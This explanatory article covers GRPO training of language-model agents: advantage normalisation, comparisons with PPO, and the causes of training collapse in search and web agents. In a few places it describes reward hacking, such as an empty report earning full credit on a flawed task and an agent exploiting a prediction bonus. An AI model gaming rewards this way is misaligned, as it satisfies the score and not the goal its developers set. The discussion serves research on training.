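# Training language-model agents together with GRPO: what it changes and how it can fail

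## How GRPO learns from comparisons within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) fine-tunes large language models by reinforcement learning. A training program runs the model several times on the same task, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematics problems, which one model answers alone. Developers have since applied it to agents (language models that act over many steps, for example by running commands or calling search tools) and to settings where several agents cooperate, compete or bargain with one another. Multi-agent GRPO is the collective name for these extensions. They differ in how they form groups and assign rewards, and much of what can go wrong with them follows from the arithmetic of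 the single-agent method.

### Reinforcement learning of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward. It is a written solution for a maths question, and the full sequence of messages, commands and results for an agent.

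At the end of the rollout a grader returns a number, the reward. Some graders are reward models, neural networks that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. Others are fixed rules, such as a program that checks the final answer against the known solution or runs a set of tests. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on training language models, reduces the whole family of methods to one shape of equation:

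change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(token | context)

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the sampled token more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the outcome was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution, but it does have to produce one sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

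Raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. If every rollout earns between 0.7 and 0.9, every token gets an upward push, although the useful information is in the small differences between the rewards. Practitioners therefore subtract a reference reward, called the baseline, from each rollout's reward and use the difference, called the advantage. The update makes a rollout's behaviour more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction, so the practical problem is finding a good baseline.

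Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dominated the early training of chatbots from human feedback, gets its baseline from a separate neural network called the value model or critic. At every token, the critic predicts the reward still to come from the text so far. If the prediction drops sharply after a certain line of a proof, PPO can lower the advantage of that line. This helps with credit assignment, which means working out which agent, turn or word earned the reward. But the critic also takes a lot of memory and compute. By Lambert's count, the simplest set-up needs the policy, a reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy, and PPO adds the critic as a fourth large model that has to be trained alongside the policy.

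*DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because the reward normally arrives only at the last one. GRPO runs the same task several times and uses the average reward as the baseline, in place of the critic's prediction.

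### The update, step by step

One round of GRPO training on one task goes as follows.

1. The current policy produces a group of G rollouts. A group is the set of rollouts whose rewards the formula compares with one another, normally replays of one task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; groups of 8 or 16 are now common.
2. The grader scores each rollout, which gives the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on.
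3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
4. An optimiser changes the policy's parameters to favour the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage over those of rollouts with a negative one, within two limits described below.

The third step gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

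and every token in the rollout receives this same number. A brilliant middle step in a failed solution counts as badly as the error that sank it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step and credits a token with the normalised scores of the steps from there on, but the single score at the end is the usual form.

The optimiser then maximises this objective, averaged over tasks:

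J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ] − β KLᵢₜ }

Here |oᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens, and t indexes those tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the older policy that produced the rollout. The clip, which GRPO inherits from PPO, removes the incentive to move this ratio too far from 1. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 under the older policy, a positive advantage stops raising the objective once the token's probability passes 0.12, and a negative advantage stops raising it once the probability falls below 0.08. When developers make a single update from each batch of fresh rollouts, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the ratio is still 1 and the clip has no effect. The clip matters when they reuse rollouts for several updates or collect them with an older copy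 of the model.

The last term penalizes drift from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the frozen reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained policy's probability. This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight (0.04 in the original runs). PPO users commonly include the penalty in the reward, but GRPO keeps it out of the reward so that it does not affect the comparison within the group.

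Many later recipes leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can be safe. A learned reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, so the policy must stay close to that text. A rule that checks the answer is equally accurate on unfamiliar text, so it doesn't require this. The argument is weaker when the grader is a language model.

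GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. According to the contribution list in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Junxiao Song proposed the algorithm, and Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu refined it. An intermediate model, R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Its developers avoided a neural reward model because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, according to the report as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

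### Small differences and equal rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation scales reward differences relative to the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four rollouts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the three failures each get an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 and the success gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73. If the rewards are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

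| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58 (three times), +1.73 | −0.25 (three times), +0.75 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.0433 | −0.58 (three times), +1.73 | −0.025 (three times), +0.075 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (four times) | 0 (four times) |

(Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives −0.5 and +1.5, which changes nothing in the argument.)

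In the first row, the winning rollout solved the task and the others did not. In the second, all four may be equally poor, and the extra 0.1 may come from a quirk of the grader, such as scoring answers with bullet points higher. The policy gets the same push in both cases. Such quirks are common when a language model does the grading. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a judge model can score an answer differently when only its presentation changes.

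How much harm this division does depends on the reward. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation lists, the reward was based on the average of up to 40 people's choices. If one list in a group matched an item that only one person had named, and the other lists matched nothing, that list got the same advantage as if it had matched an item all 40 had named. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. However, a different model trained without trouble when list length was controlled, and scaling within the group even helped, so the study treats its calculation as a worst case. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results where rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward.

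Right-or-wrong rewards are safer than continuous scores, whose standard deviation can be arbitrarily small without being zero. In a group of 16, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is zero if all the rewards are the same and at least 0.24 otherwise.

If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, whether they all succeeded or all failed, each reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes no update apart from the drift penalty, where there is one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. For right-or-wrong rewards, they give the probability that a group of G rollouts is silent as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the probability that the policy solves the task. A group of eight is silent less than 1% of the time if the policy solves the task half the time, and about two-thirds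 of the time if it solves the task one time in twenty.

Real task collections contain many such extremes. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using success rates estimated from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would yield a silent group. At 64 the share was still 17%, and the model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, so on these estimates no group size would help with them. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples other tasks until the batch is full. This avoids useless updates but requires more sampling, and it cannot produce a comparison on a task where the policy always does the same thing. Developers have seen the signal fade in this way midway through training agents that act over many turns.

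### Dropping the division: Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed the best-known repair, under the name Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It removes two divisions from the original formula.

The first is the division by the standard deviation. Without it, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, and in the last column of the table above, the real success outweighs the grader's quirk ten to one. The second is the division by the rollout's length, the 1/|oᵢ| in the objective. This factor gives a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000, so the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this accounts for part of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

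They object that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the weight of tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because rewards on those tasks have a small spread. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a group's whole update is proportional to its standard deviation under GRPO, and to the square of the standard deviation when the division is removed, as in Dr. GRPO. An evenly split group therefore produces the largest update under both rules, but lopsided groups get more relative weight under GRPO. A group of eight with a single success gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates this effect by implying that GRPO's formula all but ignores evenly contested tasks.

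Whether GRPO's extra weight on lopsided groups is a fault depends on the aim. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises steeply near p = 0 and p = 1 and so gives more weight to progress on the hardest and easiest tasks. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 artificial tasks, GRPO reached a success rate of 0.99 on the hardest quarter, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO after the same number of steps. Each simulated task had a single adjustable parameter, so the result illustrates the formula but is weak evidence about language models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the methods on a model with a billion parameters. Dr. GRPO's accuracy was higher by 0.003 and 0.018 in two runs, about as much as two runs of the same method differ by chance.

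The case for dropping the division is thus strongest when scores are noisy and fall on a scale, and rather weak when a program checks for a right answer. This matters for multi-agent work because designers often want to score the quality of a negotiation or of one agent's contribution, and there may be no program that can check it.

### How GRPO compares with PPO now

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers stopped using critics. Several later papers reported better results with them, usually at a single batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. The team made more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and changed only how advantages were computed. The tasks were two simulated control problems (balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run), maths questions with a 3-billion-parameter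 model, and computer tasks in which a 4-billion-parameter agent issued commands for up to 64 turns.

Which method scored higher depended on the batch size, the total number of rollouts used for each update (tasks times rollouts per task). The table gives the language models' average test scores in per cent. For PPO, it shows the better variant at each batch size.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | Best PPO variant |
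|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Computer tasks | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Computer tasks | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Computer tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

PPO leads when rollouts are few, and GRPO catches up when they are many. Wei and colleagues explain this by separating two ways in which an estimated update can go wrong. It can be noisy, which more rollouts will cure. It can also point in a slightly wrong direction on average, which they will not. In their approximation, the expected agreement between the estimated update and the ideal one (measured as the cosine of the angle between them) is

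c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν the noise, and c the agreement that remains with unlimited rollouts. A critic lowers ν, but because its predictions are imperfect, relying on them can also lower c. As B grows the noise term fades and c decides the matter. PPO's users can choose how far the advantage leans on the critic's predictions along the way, and variants that leaned on them lightly held level with GRPO even at large batches, whereas heavy reliance fell behind.

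GRPO recovers later on longer tasks. In the running task, its noise measure rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200, because a single final reward had to cover every action. GPU time (time on the specialised chips that run such training) follows the same pattern as the scores. On the computer tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time compared with 342 for GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less GPU time.

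The figures for agents call for some caution. They rest on one training run per setting. The 91 hours exclude roughly 50 hours of preparing the critic, which all the PPO runs shared, though PPO still takes fewer hours at that scale when those are added. The critic also saw the hidden grading tests, which the policy did not. In maths, removing such privileged information from the critic changed the average score by no more than 0.3 points, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for the computer tasks. No run involved more than one learning agent. Still, conversations among several agents produce long, compute-intensive rollouts, and their results favour a critic under those conditions, so designers who choose GRPO for multi-agent training cannot assume that it will need less compute.

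### What other learning agents change

When agents train together, each agent's environment changes as its partners or opponents learn, whereas a maths problem stays the same while the policy improves. A lesson that was right when an agent learned it can therefore become wrong. For example, an opening offer that earns a reward of 0.8 against an untrained bargaining partner may earn 0.2 a few hundred updates later, because the partner has learned to refuse it.

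GRPO handles part of this fairly well because it measures the baseline afresh each time against the current versions of the other agents, whereas a critic's predictions can lag behind. But an advantage only compares rollouts within a group. If all the rollouts in a group are bad, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage, and the advantages don't show whether play has got better or worse over time.

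The designer must then choose which rollouts to compare. In the original method, every rollout in a group starts from the same question, which makes the comparison fair. When agents take turns, only the first message of each replay responds to the same situation. By the second turn the replays have diverged, and an agent may score below average because of what its partner gave it. Some designs reduce this problem by giving each role its own baseline. Putting the agents from one play into a single group creates other problems. If they share a reward (one score for the joint result, given to every agent), their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. If they compete, one agent's gain is another's loss. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a rollout's reward depends on the others in its group. With two rollouts, a bonus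 that both receive equally, such as one for being different from each other, has no effect on training because it cancels when GRPO takes the difference between their rewards.

Sometimes this choice is just a software default. The training software used in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) computed the mean and standard deviation over every step of every rollout in the group. That pool held up to about 200 numbers, while a reader of the formula would expect four.

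The other choice is whether agents share a reward or each get their own. Suppose the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 from before are shared by a planner and a programmer over four replays. In the three failures, both agents get an advantage of −0.58, even if the plan was excellent and the programmer made a typing error. In the success, both get +1.73, even if one of them contributed nothing. Over many replays, good planning should still get a higher advantage on average, but the more agents share the reward, the more each agent's advantage reflects what the others did. Rewarding each agent for its own part ties its advantage more closely to its own work, but brings back the difficulty of writing a reward that the agent cannot satisfy in some unwanted way.

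Three terms describe how such training fails. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. Wei and colleagues removed one computer task from their tests because missing input data let an empty report receive full credit. A policy that learned to submit empty reports on that task would be hacking the reward. In strategic collapse, training drives agents into one narrow or degenerate way of playing even though better ones exist. For example, a bargaining agent might repeat the same offer whatever the other side proposes, while its messages remain fluent and within the rules. Training collapse is a breakdown of the learning itself, with garbled output, a vanishing learning signal or a sudden loss of reward.

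People often confuse strategic collapse with training collapse, because in both the rollouts come to look alike and the reward curve goes flat. Strategic collapse can also cause training collapse, because once every replay is played the same way, the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing left to compare. Reading the rollouts usually shows which it is. The terms are often used loosely. A blog post entitled *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small model that was rewarded for summaries close to 20 characters long. The model began filling the whole space allowed with random numbers, so all completions were equally long, the advantages fell to zero and improvement stopped. Those completions scored very badly on the reward as written, so this was a training collapse rather than reward hacking. The post's suggested fixes include a stronger drift penalty and a lower length limit.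 Neither would do much for a fluent agent that has settled on one bad strategy, where the designer has to change the opponents it meets or the rewards it can earn.

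## One agent over many turns: how training breaks down

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It writes some reasoning and a query, reads the documents that a search engine returns, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. A program then compares its answer with the known one, usually using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much their words overlap. Training often breaks down, and other learners can't be the cause, because only this agent learns and the search engine stays the same. Since 2025, researchers have traced several causes, both in search agents and in other agents that act alone.

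### One score for a whole search

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but a search rollout contains several decisions. Suppose the question is where the director of a film was born. In one rollout, the agent finds the film, finds the director, and then misreads the page that gives the birthplace. Its first two queries may match those of a successful rollout word for word, but they receive the same negative advantage as the misreading.

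Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often this happens. For each question, they collected the documents that successful rollouts had retrieved. They counted a step in a failed rollout as probably correct if it retrieved only documents in that collection. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised were probably correct by this test. The share was higher for early steps. The test shows only that a step found useful documents, so the true share of sound decisions could be higher or lower.

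Over many rollouts a good query should still come out ahead, but in practice it can lose probability anyway.

### Correct answers that become less likely

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in the style of Search-R1, an open pipeline for training search agents. They tracked the probability that the policy assigned to its own correct rollouts, which GRPO is supposed to raise. In one run, this probability hardly moved at first, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. After that it dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and the reward collapsed. Deng and colleagues call the stagnation or fall in this probability "lazy likelihood displacement".

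It happens because an update that makes one piece of text less likely also affects similar text. According to their analysis, a failed rollout lowers the probability of a successful one most strongly when the policy already assigns the failed text a low probability, which makes the correction larger, and its internal representations of the two rollouts are close. Search agents often meet both conditions. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout. The documents also differ in style from the model's own writing, which makes the policy's predictions of the next text less confident. Lower confidence makes the next corrections larger, which lowers confidence further.

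To see the effect of single updates, they sampled eight rollouts per question, kept the questions with both correct and incorrect rollouts, and applied one GRPO update per question, each from the same starting parameters. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct rollouts less likely on more than half of the questions. The sample was small (at most 50 questions), but the result shows that the updates themselves lower the probability of correct answers.

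Their remedy adds a penalty only when the probability of a whole action falls, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, they report average improvements over ordinary GRPO of 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model. When Wu and colleagues tested the remedy with their own training data, it prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B and raised the average F1 from 49.2 to 54.7 out of 100, an 11% improvement. It also worked on a Llama model, but training Qwen2.5-3B with it did not produce a usable model.

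Wu and colleagues' runs of ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205 on the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 292 of 410 on the 3-billion-parameter one. The output turned into a mixture of letters and symbols, and then into one word repeated. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. Advantages sum to zero across the rollouts in a group, so the imbalance presumably arises because failed rollouts contribute more tokens. Wu and colleagues suspect that training kept pushing the policy away from fluent text that gave a wrong answer, until it could no longer produce fluent text.

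Their method, CalibAdv, shrinks the penalty on a step in proportion to the share of its documents that successful rollouts also retrieved. For the final answer, it scales up the positive advantages until they balance the negative ones. It also excludes from the update the fixed marker that opens each piece of reasoning. None of the three models they trained this way collapsed, and Qwen2.5-7B reached an average F1 of 56.7. CalibAdv works differently from Deng and colleagues' penalty, but both limit the damage that failed rollouts do to good text, and both kept training stable where ordinary GRPO failed. This is fairly good evidence that such damage is a cause of the collapse.

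### Stuck at the minimum reward

GRPO can be unable to recover a policy that has degraded into garbled output. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each question requires facts from more than one document. The agent had up to three turns to choose documents from a fixed pool and answer. The reward was the F1 score, or −2.0 if the output broke the required format or the agent answered without reading anything.

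| Training step | F1 with GRPO | Format violations with GRPO | F1 with CIGPO | Format violations with CIGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

By the end of the GRPO run, every rollout in every group earned −2.0, the lowest possible score. All advantages were therefore zero, and the rewards provided no signal for improving the policy.

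This deadlock explains why the agent never recovered, but not why it declined between steps 50 and 100. Many groups must still have contained both a valid answer and a violation during that period, and GRPO would have penalised the violation. Dou attributes the decline to the lack of any reward for the intermediate turns. The group size of two may also have contributed. Two unequal rewards always give advantages of −1 and +1, so a pair of answers scoring 0.50 and 0.51 moved the policy as much as a good answer paired with a violation. Small groups also stop providing a training signal sooner. If nine in ten rollouts break the format independently, about 81% of groups of two contain only violations, compared with 19% of groups of 16. Dou's hardware ruled out larger groups, so their effect remains untested.

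CIGPO, Dou's remedy, rewards each reading turn for how much the new document helps. A frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of the known answer before and after the document, and the reward for the turn is

log p(answer | question, documents so far) − log p(answer | question, earlier documents)

A document that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.10 earns log 5, or about 1.6. Rollouts that all end in a format violation can still earn different rewards for their earlier turns, so GRPO can compare them. Training stayed stable and F1 kept rising, but the share of answers that exactly matched the known one fell from 24% at step 100 to 15% at step 200. The method needs the right answer during training, and Dou tested it on one model and one dataset.

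### A small bonus that took over the training

Rewards for intermediate turns can also do great harm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding and moving an object. The agent had 50 steps and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicted simple features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction. The agent received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. Over an episode these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus could not exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

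Even so, every ALFWorld run that kept this bonus under ordinary GRPO collapsed, whether the Qwen3 model had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion model reached 34% success at training step 25 but stayed at zero from step 85 on. By the end, its predictions were always right, but it used all 50 steps allowed per task without completing any. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories of the brain: if a creature aims to avoid surprise, why doesn't it stay in a dark room?

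The cause was the division by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group fails, all get the same task reward, and their total rewards differ mainly because of the bonus. The division scales up even tiny differences to a standard size, so giving the bonus less weight does not help. Cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 left the largest advantages at about 7 in magnitude, and the agent still collapsed. Without the division, the largest advantages were about 0.1. Advantages could reach 7 only because the software pooled the rewards of all the steps in a group. As the agent succeeded less often, more groups failed completely, and more of the training pushed it to be predictable.

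Experiments that changed one component at a time confirmed this. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate over the last six evaluations of each run.

| Prediction bonus | Division by the standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | Yes, but completely failed groups left out | 39.6% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |

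The bonus did not help even when it was harmless. A random bonus with the same spread, which the agent could not influence, cut success to 23% rather than to zero, so the full collapse also depended on a signal the agent could exploit. Removing the division after an agent had collapsed did not restore its success rate. Most of these figures come from single runs with a quarter of the usual training budget, but the author registered the predictions in advance and the collapse occurred in eleven separate runs.

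The normalisation changed which behaviour the training reinforced. The reward as written still favoured success by a hundred to one, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense. Right-or-wrong rewards are relatively safe when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but a bonus of at most 0.1 was enough to remove that safety. Dou's bonus for useful documents ran under the same kind of normalisation without such harm, perhaps because the agent could raise it only by finding documents that led a frozen model to give the right answer a higher probability.

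### Repetition and the loss of other methods

Some training runs improve at first and then break down. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on four tasks. A model with 0.5 billion parameters played three small games: Bandit (choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Frozen Lake (crossing a slippery grid). A model with 3 billion parameters bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both GRPO and PPO succeeded on WebShop. On Bandit and Sokoban, the reward rose and then collapsed with both methods, but the collapse came later with PPO.

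Early rollouts on Bandit contained varied reasoning about what the names of the options implied, but later ones repeated a single template. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". Training reinforces a phrase or line of reasoning that happened to earn a reward, and the policy then generates more of it, which becomes new training data. The agent's strategy collapses first, and training can collapse later. A drop in the spread of rewards within groups often gave early warning. In a PPO run on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped at step 40, when the agent was close to its best performance, and the average reward did not collapse until step 90. Sudden jumps in update size came later, and training was unlikely to recover after them.

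The written reasoning also shrank, from 307 tokens to 90 on Sokoban over 200 steps. This did little harm in that game, since agents trained without written reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles and those trained with it solved 21.5%. The difference was larger on Bandit with options that the agents had not seen in training (81% without reasoning and 100% with it). Rewarding only the final result provides no incentive for reasoning that a game does not require, and some rollouts received high rewards even though their reasoning did not match the state of the game.

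Their remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the quarter of starting positions where rewards vary most. It also adds a critic, drops the drift penalty and loosens the clip for tokens that are becoming more likely. With PPO on Frozen Lake, discarding the quarter of positions with the least varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and discarding half prevented it. The filtering helped GRPO only modestly. It selects tasks where the agent's behavior still varies, but it can't restore a way of playing that the policy has already lost.

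Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, propose a general theory of this narrowing, for models that answer a question in one go. They define a strategy by how training affects it: rollouts belong to the same strategy if updates tend to raise or lower their probabilities together. To a first approximation, an update on rollout j changes the log-probability of rollout i by

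η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), Aⱼ is the advantage, and U is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. If the product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, reinforcing one rollout also strengthens the other. If it is negative, reinforcing one weakens the other. On maths problems, solutions that used the same method had much more positive products than solutions that used different methods, so these strategies correspond roughly to methods in the everyday sense.

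The proof translates parameter updates into changes in each strategy's share of the probability, and treats the shares as competitors. Its first theorem states that, for small learning rates and as long as accuracy stays above zero, nearly all the probability for a question ends up on one strategy. The second states that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, of the order of

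m × N^(P − γ)

where N is the number of test questions, m the smallest number of strategies that the untrained model has for any question, P the accuracy, and γ the chance that an answer to one question is also the right answer to another. Training keeps reducing the number of strategies until it is too low for the accuracy, which then has to fall.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from the theorems to the crash. A model could presumably solve every problem by one good method, and the formula appears to allow this. For 500 questions with four strategies each, an accuracy of 70% and γ near zero, the formula gives a minimum of about 310 strategies (ignoring constants), which is fewer than one per question. Huang and colleagues fill this gap with a separate argument about entropy, and they accept that some runs will not collapse.

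Their experiments are more persuasive. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of competition maths problems, eventually crashed with GRPO and four variants of it, on models from two families. Their warning index compares the gradients of the rollouts in a group. It is about 1 when the rollouts are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. It passed its alarm level of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives each question four hints, each suggesting a different method, and slows down whichever method is gaining fastest. Another model writes the hints in advance. Mesh Learning raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 43.3% to 56.7%. The hints alone left it at 43.3%, so the gain depended on balancing the methods. But AIME has only 30 problems, and the gain amounts to four of them.

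On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the methods narrowed without a crash. This agrees with the theory, because with four options the answer to one question is often right for another, so the minimum disappears. The resemblance to the Echo Trap suggests a shared cause, but nobody has yet shown one, and none of these tests involved tools or several turns.

### GRPO or its settings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that GRPO itself is unsuited to tasks with many turns. When a Qwen3 model crashed on WebShop, they tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the drift penalty, and using more questions with fewer rollouts for each. The last change delayed the crash, and the others made almost no difference. They blame GRPO's use of a single advantage for all turns and the noise in estimating it from a few rollouts.

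Their alternative brings back PPO's critic but has it predict once per turn instead of at every token. In the simplest case, the advantage of a turn is the predicted reward after it minus the predicted reward before it, and every token of the agent's response gets that same advantage. A wrong final answer then doesn't necessarily count against an early query that improved the agent's chances. The table gives average rewards.

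| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, critic at every token | PPO, critic once per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Sokoban is the best evidence for their view, since GRPO failed there with both models. On WebShop, switching off Qwen3's long reasoning mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With it off, GRPO reached 0.78 instead of crashing, far above what either form of PPO achieved with it on. A critic doesn't always prevent collapse either, since Wang and colleagues saw PPO collapse on Sokoban with a smaller model.

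Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) emphasize the learning rate and the choice of tasks in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to complete small web tasks from MiniWoB by clicking and typing. Their version of GRPO already left out the division by the standard deviation. They varied the learning rate, the drift penalty and other settings across 18 runs, most of which started from an agent that solved 49.1% of the test episodes.

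At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ the trained agent solved 52.7%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. At 1 × 10⁻⁵ it solved 33.3%, and at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it solved none. A drift penalty prevented the collapse at the highest rate, but the agent then succeeded and failed on exactly the same episodes as before training, so the penalty worked by keeping its behaviour unchanged. Huang and colleagues prove that a penalty that is weak compared with the differences in reward cannot stop one strategy from taking over. Starting with small steps and reducing them again towards the end of training also prevented the collapse on MiniWoB, but did not improve the agent.

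The same recipe did work on other tasks. Gan and colleagues picked ten on which the untrained agent succeeded more often when it sampled tokens at random than when it always took the most probable one. Training raised success on these tasks from 20% to 42%. On the original tasks, random sampling had done worse than taking the most probable token, so the rollouts contained little that was better than what the agent already did. Developers can compare the two sampling methods on their own tasks before training.

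These results show that a high learning rate can ruin an agent even when GRPO's normalisation plays no part. They do not explain the crashes in *Turn-PPO*, where Li and colleagues used a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a third of the rate that was harmless on MiniWoB (although safe rates differ between models and tasks). Batch size is a more likely reason for GRPO's disadvantage there. *Turn-PPO* used 256 rollouts per update on WebShop and 512 on Sokoban. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on computer tasks, PPO was still well ahead of GRPO at batch sizes in this range. Li and colleagues kept the number of rollouts fixed when they adjusted the other settings, so GRPO might have survived on Sokoban with a larger batch.

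## Two models that write and code together for one shared reward

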